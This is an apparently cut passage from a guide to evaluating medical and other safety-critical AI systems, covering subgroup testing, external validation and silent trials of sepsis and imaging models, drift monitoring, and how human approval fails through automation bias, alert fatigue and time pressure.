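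An invented example shows how little a rare group affects the average. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease. Of these, 950 have a common form, which the model detects 94% of the time, and 50 have a rare form, which it detects 40% of the time. Overall sensitivity is

(950 × 0.94 + 50 × 0.40) / 1,000 = (893 + 20) / 1,000 = 91.3%.

Overall sensitivity would still be 89.3% if the model missed every patient with the rare form, and 94.3% if it caught them all. A buyer who sees only the overall figure has almost no chance of noticing the difference.

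The 40% is itself uncertain, because it comes from only 50 patients. For a share p measured on n cases, a rough 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Here that gives 0.40 ± 0.14, or 26% to 54%. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small groups, is 28% to 54%. Even the top of either range is far below 94%, so 50 cases are enough to show that the model has a serious weakness, but too few to show whether it catches a third of these patients or half. If there were only 10 rare cases and the model caught four, the Wilson interval would be 17% to 69%.

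Turning the rough formula around gives the number of cases needed for a chosen margin of error m:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m².

A margin of error of 10 percentage points requires 93 rare cases, and a margin of 5 points requires 369. About 100 is a sensible target for a useful estimate, though a test in which the model makes no errors needs a different calculation. Only one in 20 patients with the disease has the rare form, so a random sample would need about 2,000 patients with the disease to include 100 rare cases. Searching the records for rare cases and testing them as a separate group usually takes less work.

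### Carrying out the check

The reviewer first finds out who recorded the labels and why. In the study by Zech and colleagues, software produced the Mount Sinai labels from radiologists' written reports and counted a scan as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. This may explain part of the hospital's very high pneumonia rate. For eye data, Alutaibi and Alazmi suggest checking whether any patient has different labels for the left and right eyes. If no patient in the whole collection does, somebody probably labelled patients rather than eyes.

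The reviewer then compares the label with a better measure of the outcome among patients who have the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. This does not always require a large dataset. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a tool its developers used to identify the least biased of three possible labels in a cost-prediction problem like Obermeyer's, using records from only 1,024 patients, 3% of those available.

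Next, before seeing any results, the reviewer lists the groups and rare cases to test. If someone compares 40 groups after the fact, about two will seem to differ by chance alone, and a supplier could dismiss a real failure as one of those two. Clinicians should help write the list, which should cover age, sex, race, form of the disease, equipment and current treatments. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises marking such groups within the test set and evaluating the model on each. This is possible only if the records contain the information needed to identify them.

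Clinical records often lack the information needed to identify the cases where a model fails. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that accuracy can fall because of differences in the image signal that no clinical record mentions. A list of groups to check also can't include one that nobody has thought of. A specialist should therefore look through the model's errors for patterns, which is how the radiologist found the missing drains. Software can help by grouping similar cases. In the work of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, this grouping separated X-rays with drains from those without fairly well but was of little use on X-rays of bones and joints. When a search turns up a new group, the reviewer should confirm the weakness on fresh cases.

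Groups also overlap, so a weakness that seems to belong to one may come from another. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined mammogram models and accounted for this overlap. It found that missed abnormalities were significantly associated with one visual sign, a distortion in the tissue pattern, but not with race or breast density. Collecting more images by race alone might not have fixed the problem.

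To test for a shortcut, the reviewer can first check whether the suspected cue alone predicts the label. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested image sharpness and contrast this way in COVID-19 X-rays. Both cues predicted the diagnosis in a popular dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three curated by medical professionals. A positive result means that a shortcut is available but, as *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) notes, does not prove that a particular model uses it.

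The reviewer therefore also needs to run the model with the cue removed or swapped. An edited image may confuse a model because it looks odd, so the reviewer should make a similar edit elsewhere in the image for comparison, as DeGrave and colleagues did with their random patches. If editing isn't practical, the reviewer can use real cases without the cue, such as patients with untreated collapsed lungs. Good results at another hospital do not replace this test. DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts, such as guessing from a patient's sex, may work equally well in both places.

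Finally, the report should give the worst group's result beside the average, with the number of cases and the range of uncertainty. For the invented disease, using Wilson intervals, it would look like this:

| Patients | Cases | Detected | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 913 | 91.3% | 89% to 93% |
| Common form | 950 | 893 | 94% | 92% to 95% |
| Rare form | 50 | 20 | 40% | 28% to 54% |

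It also helps to report how often clinicians detect each form without the model. If they also find only 40% of the rare cases, the model may still be worth buying. If they find 80%, the hospital should keep its existing checks for the rare form or wait until the supplier has fixed the model.

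## Testing the system where it will work, before and after launch

A model can predict the right outcome and do well for every group in its maker's data, yet still fail at the hospital that buys it. The buyer or its reviewer therefore tests it again in four steps. The first is external validation, which tests the finished model on data from places or times not used to build it. The second is a silent trial, in which the model runs on live cases but staff don't see its output. In the third, a few staff use it under close supervision. In the fourth, after the full launch, somebody keeps checking it for as long as it runs. The early steps are cheap and put no patients at risk, but only the later ones show what happens when people act on the output.

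### Why accuracy changes from place to place

Patients differ between hospitals, and sepsis is harder to identify in some patients than in others. Many signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also appear in people who are very ill for other reasons. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the sepsis model from the software company Epic did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested how well a newer version predicted whether patients would develop sepsis within eight hours. Its AUC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

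Equipment and record-keeping differ too. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development. In one, the rate of false alarms varied with the make of the scanner. In another, a change in laboratory tests was one cause of harmful shifts in the data.

The timing of data matters because a model can only use what is already in the patient's record. The newer Epic model is unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan developed in that hour with no blood count, compared with 10% at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so the same model was unreliable for a larger share of septic patients at Michigan.

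### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's first sepsis model, released in 2018, calculated a score from 0 to 100 from a patient's record and updated it every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

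In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan published what it described as the first independent validation. The researchers looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis using criteria close to those of US health agencies, and they counted an alert whenever the score reached 6, the threshold their hospital used. The AUC was 0.63. Their published totals are enough to rebuild the full table:

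| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases (67%), even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Of the 6,971 stays with alerts, 843 were actual cases, a positive predictive value of 12%. Picking patients at random would have given about 7%, so an alert carried only a little information.

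Many of the 843 correct alerts also gave staff no new information. Only 183 were for patients who had not received antibiotics on time. The hospital would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one such patient.

The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came largely from different definitions of sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use differently. Epic had also set the start of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics, so the model was trained to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but measured something that mattered less to hospitals and patients.

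*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much timing mattered, using 77,582 stays at the same medical centre. The AUC was 0.87 with every score up to discharge, but 0.62 with only the scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Also excluding scores that came after clinicians had ordered fluids, antibiotics or a relevant test lowered it to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed such an order before the patient met the criteria. A reviewer who doesn't check when the scores were produced could therefore report any of these three figures for the same model.

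Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports Epic's reply. The company said the researchers had ignored the tuning that hospitals must do before using the model, and had used a low threshold suited to a rapid-response team willing to check many patients. It also said customers could see the model's full formula. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic also cited a sample of 11,500 patients in which the system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients.

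Tuning might well have helped, but the point about the threshold is weak. Epic itself recommended a threshold between 5 and 8. With a higher one, the model would have missed more than 67% of cases, and its AUC would have been the same because AUC does not depend on the threshold.

### Later versions and what they show

In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can train on their own records. Wong and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2021 study, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had trained it this way. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the company's own figures, while the old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August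 2025.

The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than expected. The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases at Michigan (0.60 × 0.70) and 54% at Emory.

Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy silently on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals and scored it against three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on the definition. Easy cases also raised the overall figure. About 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Under the definition used in training, the AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from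 the emergency department. A hospital that wants alerts for its wards should ask for the AUC among admitted patients.

Dutta and colleagues also repeated the timing test. Dropping the scores that followed an order for blood cultures or antibiotics made little difference, a much better result than the first version's. But dropping those that followed the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75.

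Evaluators also have to choose whether to count patients or predictions. Most studies take each patient's highest score and test whether it separated those with sepsis from the rest, but staff receive alerts one at a time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods at three hospitals that were running the general version, without local training. Counting patients gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Checking every hour whether a recent high score preceded sepsis within eight hours gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one.

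Tuttle and colleagues then simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after each alert, a common way to reduce the burden on staff. The AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later, correct ones. The other two studies found much higher accuracy per prediction (0.84 in Dutta and colleagues' eight-hour test), so the lack of local training or the hour-by-hour averaging may explain part of Tuttle and colleagues' result. Either way, a hospital that plans to mute alerts should test the model with muting switched on.

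### How to carry out external validation, and how often anyone does

The reviewer fixes the software version and threshold, takes every eligible patient from a recent period, and runs the model for each moment using only what the record held at that moment. This last step is easy to get wrong. A database may list a blood test result under the time a nurse drew the blood, even though the result arrived two hours later. A test on old records would then give the model information it would not have in use.

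Models often lose some accuracy in such tests, but the size of the loss varies. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani, 2026) describes a heart-disease model whose AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.83 on outside data, and a kidney-disease model that went from 0.885 to 0.861. A liver model that scored 0.816 in its original population scored 0.746 in one outside group and 0.793 in another. The liver studies defined the disease differently in each group, which may explain part of the apparent loss.

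Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, found external validation uncommon among 275 publications. But their screening set aside many papers whose main strength was external validation, so the review can't show how rare it is. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* gives better evidence. It covers 36 commercial products that analyse eye images. Seven had no published peer-reviewed evidence and eight had only one validation study. Of the 131 studies, 38% were independent of the manufacturer, and only 27% reported the model version. Without the version, a buyer can't tell whether a study tested the product on sale.

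External validation can reveal unsuitable thresholds, poor performance on local patients and definitions that don't match local practice. But it doesn't use the live connection between the hospital's equipment and the model, so it can't find faults there.

### What a silent trial adds

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads ultrasound images of children's swollen kidneys and predicts which will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on the original test data, but 0.50 when a research team ran it silently on new patients from August to December 2020. The model had flagged all 523 kidneys, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity, the share of kidneys not needing surgery that it correctly left unflagged, was zero.

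The team first suspected differences between the patient groups. The new group was younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. Both differences were statistically significant, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were processed JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files, some of them unprocessed. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before running the model, the AUC rose to 0.84 without any change to the model. After the team retrained the model, the AUC reached 0.92 in a second silent trial with 711 kidneys.

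A test on archived JPEGs could easily have missed this fault. The case also shows the risk of accepting the first plausible explanation for a drop in accuracy. If the team had blamed the patients' ages, it might have spent months collecting images of younger children.

A silent trial should record more than accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends also measuring missing data, delays in producing a prediction, and how often the model is run on patients of a kind it was not built for. The results can directly inform the decision to launch. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS project in Britain whose team used a silent trial to choose the software's settings and prepare its formal safety case. Teams have little agreed guidance, though, and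 Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports huge variation in how they run these trials and what they measure.

The trial has to last long enough to collect enough cases. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a month and a 3% rate of sepsis has 30 cases a month, so it needs more than three months to collect 100. If one case in ten is a dialysis patient, collecting 100 of those would take almost three years, so for rare groups it is better to test the system on old records.

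The same approach suits a tool that sorts alarms in a power-grid control room. Engineers can replay last year's alarms, then run the tool on live alarms without showing operators its output. But a quiet six months won't include a regional blackout, when the tool would matter most, so the engineers would have to test it for blackouts in a simulator.

A silent trial cannot show whether staff will respond well or whether patients will benefit, as Dutta and colleagues say of their own results.

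### Starting with limited use

The next step is to show the output to a small group, such as the staff of one ward, who keep doing their usual checks. Before starting, the hospital should write down what would make it stop, such as a missed case that the old procedure would have caught. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking the number of alerts, how often staff override them, how quickly staff act, and changes in tests, treatment and patients' outcomes. Limited use can reveal alert fatigue, extra work for nurses and unnecessary treatment, which don't show up while the output is hidden from staff.

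It is also the best chance to find out whether the system helps, but simply comparing results before and after can mislead. Dutta and colleagues discuss a study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after the introduction of alerts from Epic's model. They caution that greater awareness may have led staff to identify milder cases. Suppose a hospital records 100 sepsis patients a year, of whom 20 die. After the launch, staff also record 50 patients with mild sepsis whom they would have missed before, and two of them die. The recorded death rate falls from 20% to about 15%, although the same people die as would have died without the alerts.

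A fairer test introduces the system on different wards in random order and compares deaths among all similar patients, whether or not anyone recorded sepsis. One ward is usually too small to show a difference in deaths or to reveal a rare harm, and a good result there may not hold on a ward with sicker patients or fewer nurses.

### Drift and how to watch for it

Drift is a change in a system's accuracy over time, caused by changes in its inputs, its surroundings or the system itself. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, a pandemic may change which patients come in, or a supplier may update the software. Abdelqader and colleagues write that most medical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated.

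Drift can occur even when a model's AUC is stable. One study in El Arab and colleagues' review found that calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, got worse while the model still ranked patients about as well. If every patient's predicted risk doubled, the ranking would stay the same, and so would the AUC, but many more patients would cross the threshold for an alert.

To investigate a problem later, the hospital needs a log of each prediction: the time, the inputs and any missing values, the software version, the score, the threshold, whether an alert appeared, who saw it and what they did. It should also log every time the system should have produced a score but didn't. For a language model, the log should include the full input, the output and any corrections by staff. The hospital can rerun a fixed set of test cases every week to detect changes the supplier hasn't announced.

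True outcomes are harder to get. Staff learn what happened to the patients they check after an alert, but missed cases are among the patients who had no alert, so somebody has to review a random sample of those patients' records. If reviewers examine 300 of 10,000 such records and find three cases of sepsis, the best estimate is 100 missed cases, with a 95% range of about 34 to 290. A team can also find missed cases by having consultants read cases a second time and by tracking patients who come back, as happened in one staged launch that El Arab and colleagues describe.

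Alarm thresholds have to allow for chance. Suppose a model normally detects 80% of cases and the hospital confirms 50 cases a month. The standard error is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 50) = 0.057,

or about 6 percentage points. An alarm set two standard errors below normal would go off when the model detected 34 or fewer of the 50. That would happen by chance in about 3% of months. If sensitivity really fell to 70%, the alarm would go off in only about 43% of months, but the chance of at least one alarm within three months would be about 82%. A hospital that tracked 20 separate groups this way, each with 50 cases a month, would get at least one false alarm in nearly half of all months. It could ask for a second bad month before acting on a group's result, unless the possible harm is severe.

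Because outcomes arrive slowly, the hospital should also watch signals that change sooner. These triggers are illustrations for a sepsis alert:

| What to watch | When a problem shows | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Software version and settings | At once | Any change the hospital did not approve |
| Missing or late inputs | Within a day | Twice the usual share of missing blood results |
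| Share of patients with an alert | Within days | A rate outside the range seen in the silent trial |
| Response by staff | Within weeks | Staff take twice as long to respond |
| Sensitivity | After a month or more | 34 or fewer of 50 cases detected |

Each hospital has to choose its own numbers. El Arab and colleagues found only limited evidence from live monitoring, mostly from rich countries and weighted towards radiology. They caution against treating their findings as proven standards.

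The hospital's own team can handle most alarms, such as a broken laboratory connection. Any new release or serious incident calls for another review. The team should also call the reviewer back if it can't find the cause of an alarm, or if the hospital changes its record system or wants to use the model for a new kind of patient. Staff may need to return to the old procedure while the cause of an alarm is unknown, so the hospital should keep that procedure in working order.

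### When a useful alert spoils the evidence

Monitoring can make a useful alert look worse than it is, because the alert changes the outcomes that the hospital later uses to judge it. Suppose a model flags 300 patients, 100 of whom would deteriorate without help, and misses another 25 who also deteriorate. Its positive predictive value is 33% and its sensitivity is 80%. Now suppose that staff respond to the alerts and prevent 60 of the 100 deteriorations. The records show 40 deteriorations among the 300 flagged patients and 25 among the rest. The positive predictive value appears to have fallen to 13% and the sensitivity to 62%, even though the model predicts as well as before.

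If the developer retrained the model on these records, it would learn to classify patients like those 60 as safe and might stop flagging them. One study in El Arab and colleagues' review showed that successful models can appear to get worse in this way, and that monitoring that accounts for this effect can prevent harmful retraining.

The bias can also run the other way. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, among other criteria. An alert can prompt those orders, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. The researchers found no significant change in the overall rate of sepsis after the new model's launch, which is reassuring. But the alerts could have changed which patients were labeled septic without changing the overall rate. The old model had also been prompting orders for years at all four sites, so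 the earlier rate already reflected its influence.

Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. They write that the problem has no standard solution. A hospital launching its first such system has more options. It can keep the silent trial's results as a baseline. If it introduces the alerts ward by ward, it can also run the model silently in the wards still waiting, to measure its accuracy where it doesn't influence treatment. After the full launch, the hospital can ask clinicians who don't know which patients had alerts to judge from the earlier notes whether each patient was already getting worse. It should also compare treatments and deaths with those from before the launch, since a fall in positive predictive value may be good news if fewer patients are dying.

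## Testing the system together with the people who use it

An organisation that knows its system makes mistakes often relies on a person to catch them, such as a radiologist who confirms the finding or an officer who approves the target. This works only if that person notices that an output is wrong, has time to check it and can still do the job without the system. Experiments and accidents show that these conditions are often not met, so the reviewer needs to test the system and its users together.

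### Four ways that approval fails

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a radiologist who thinks a scan looks healthy may change her mind because the software marked it as suspicious.

Alert fatigue is almost the opposite. Staff who receive too many false alarms stop paying attention to alerts, including the correct ones. Epic's sepsis model produced 24 false alerts for every true one in Tuttle and colleagues' hour-by-hour test. At that rate, a nurse who dismissed every alert unread would be right 96% of the time.

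People who have let a system do part of their work for months may lose some of the skill they need to spot its mistakes and to take over when it breaks down. Even a skilled and sceptical person may approve a wrong output when there is no time to look at the evidence.

Each problem leaves different traces in the records:

| Problem | What the records may show | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
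| Automation bias | Staff accept wrong outputs almost as often as right ones | The errors were impossible to see at the time |
| Alert fatigue | Staff close alerts within seconds, and more often as alerts multiply | Most of the alerts really are false |
| Loss of skill | Staff do worse during an outage than they did before the launch | The patients during the outage were harder to diagnose |
| Time pressure | Approvals get faster as the queue grows, and fewer people open the evidence | The extra cases were easy |

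The records are more useful if people write down their own judgement before they see the output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists did this and also gave a reason for each change they made after seeing the AI's output. Their reasons for changing a mammogram's rating varied, and sometimes the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than themselves, which a log of final ratings would not have shown.

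### Doctors given wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. The radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

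| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated. A wrong rating also doesn't always change what happens to the patient.

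Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which had nine readers examine 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each group made only 30 readings per condition, so the study could have missed a small effect on the very experienced readers.

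Warning people that an AI system is unreliable may not stop them from relying on it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians followed a system's wrong advice on chest X-rays even after such a warning.

### Doctors working with language models

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored a median of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had the model may have trusted it too little, or not known how to use it well. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*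 notes that a later trial found a modest improvement, and that the benefits may be larger when doctors are trained in AI.

A more recent randomised trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, found a clearer benefit. General cardiologists who used Google's AMIE model made fewer errors overall than those who worked without it. The cardiologists using it reported clinically significant hallucinations, or invented statements, in 6.5% of its responses. They caught most of these, and the model corrected itself when they questioned it. The 6.5% comes from their reports, so it may leave out hallucinations they didn't notice.

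A supplier that tests its product only with senior specialists could miss both its main benefit and its main danger, because the people who gain most from a model may also be the easiest for it to mislead. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain.

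### Whether doctors lose their skill

The best-known evidence of lost skill is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology). The study covered colonoscopies that doctors did without AI at four Polish centres that had started using it to spot growths in the bowel. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

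*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using AI, while using it and after they stopped using it. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Among inexperienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Among experienced doctors, it went from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's results after AI differed significantly from those before it.

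But the Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish study. The confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Until there is better evidence, a hospital can have its doctors do some examinations without AI and compare the results with those from before AI was introduced.

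### Aircraft identification against the clock

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shapes of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

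When the advice came from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer. The chance peaked at 25% for people with a moderate amount and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. But these figures combine right and wrong advice, and changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong.

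Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the others. Military training may explain the difference, but the study can't show that it does, partly because the cadets took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. The test also didn't put anyone's life at stake.

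Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. The trial counts suggest that this figure includes trials in which people's first answer was already right, so the true rate is probably lower. Still, too little trust in a system can also cause deaths. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

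### The Patriot shootings

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and classifies them. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US units used it in 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft, killing three crew members.

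The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Its criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from around the world. The Tornado's transponder should have identified it as friendly but had failed, probably without warning in the cockpit. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, though Hawley puts it at less than 10 seconds. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

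According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US investigators found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. An auditor who checked only whether a human had correctly approved the launch would have found nothing wrong.

Commanders then tried to add a second human check. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) reports that they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone switched it to ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, and one fired automatically. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

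The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different account, based on the military's summary of its inquiry. According to the summary, two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile. Each took the others' reports as confirmation, and the command centre ordered the launch. In Hawley's account, by contrast, the officer didn't realise what the order would do.

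The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights during a period with only nine missile engagements. It judged that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war, and called for more operator control. Hawley agrees that some attacks would come too fast for people to control each launch. But he criticises the Army for trusting the system without question and for training crews mainly in rote drills, which did little to prepare them to supervise it. He also faults the testing. Earlier tests had shown that the software misclassified aircraft, and the Army assumed operators would compensate, but nobody tested whether they could.

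### How to run a test with planted errors

The reviewer can measure how often people catch a system's mistakes by planting known errors among real cases. The cases should be old ones with confirmed outcomes, so that nobody treats a patient or attacks a target because of a planted error. Real errors from the silent trial are best, because invented ones may be easier to spot. The planted errors should include false alarms, missed cases and, for a language model, fluent summaries with one wrong fact. A careful person should be able to detect each error from the information available at work. If nobody could, human approval offers no protection against that kind of error, and the reviewer should report this separately.

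The errors should also be fairly rare. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions in their main set wrong, which may keep people more alert than a system that is nearly always right would. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If 5% of outputs are wrong, 20 doctors who each judge 100 cases will meet 100 errors. If they catch 60, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is roughly 50% to 69%. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because one doctor's answers tend to resemble each other.

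The reviewer then compares the results of the person alone, the system alone and the two together. Each person can judge some cases with the system and others without it, in random order. If the same people must judge the same cases twice, they need time to forget the cases in between. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, left six weeks between readings. The scoring should ignore differences that don't matter to the patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* does this by grouping mammogram ratings by the care they would lead to.

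Finally, the reviewer repeats the test with less time per case, to match the busiest shift. These are invented results for 1,000 cases, of which the system gets 100 wrong:

| | Three minutes per case | Thirty seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone: correct | 850 | 780 |
| System alone: correct | 900 | 900 |
| Both together: correct | 937 | 884 |
| Wrong outputs that people corrected | 55 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
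| Right outputs that people changed to wrong ones | 18 of 900 | 36 of 900 |

With three minutes, people improve on the system. With thirty seconds they make it slightly worse, and they miss four errors in five.

Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that people correct, and f the share of right outputs that they spoil. People improve overall accuracy only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f.

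If a system is wrong 1% of the time and people wrongly change 2% of its correct outputs, they will lower its overall accuracy even if they correct every error. Approval may still be worthwhile if the errors they correct would have killed someone and the ones they introduce are minor. The reviewer should therefore count dangerous errors separately.

This test mostly measures automation bias and the effect of time pressure. Alert fatigue builds up over weeks, so the reviewer should repeat the test after staff have used the system for a few months. Some planted cases should also involve a real danger that the system doesn't flag, because people who wait for an alert may not look for themselves.

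### What to require before relying on human approval

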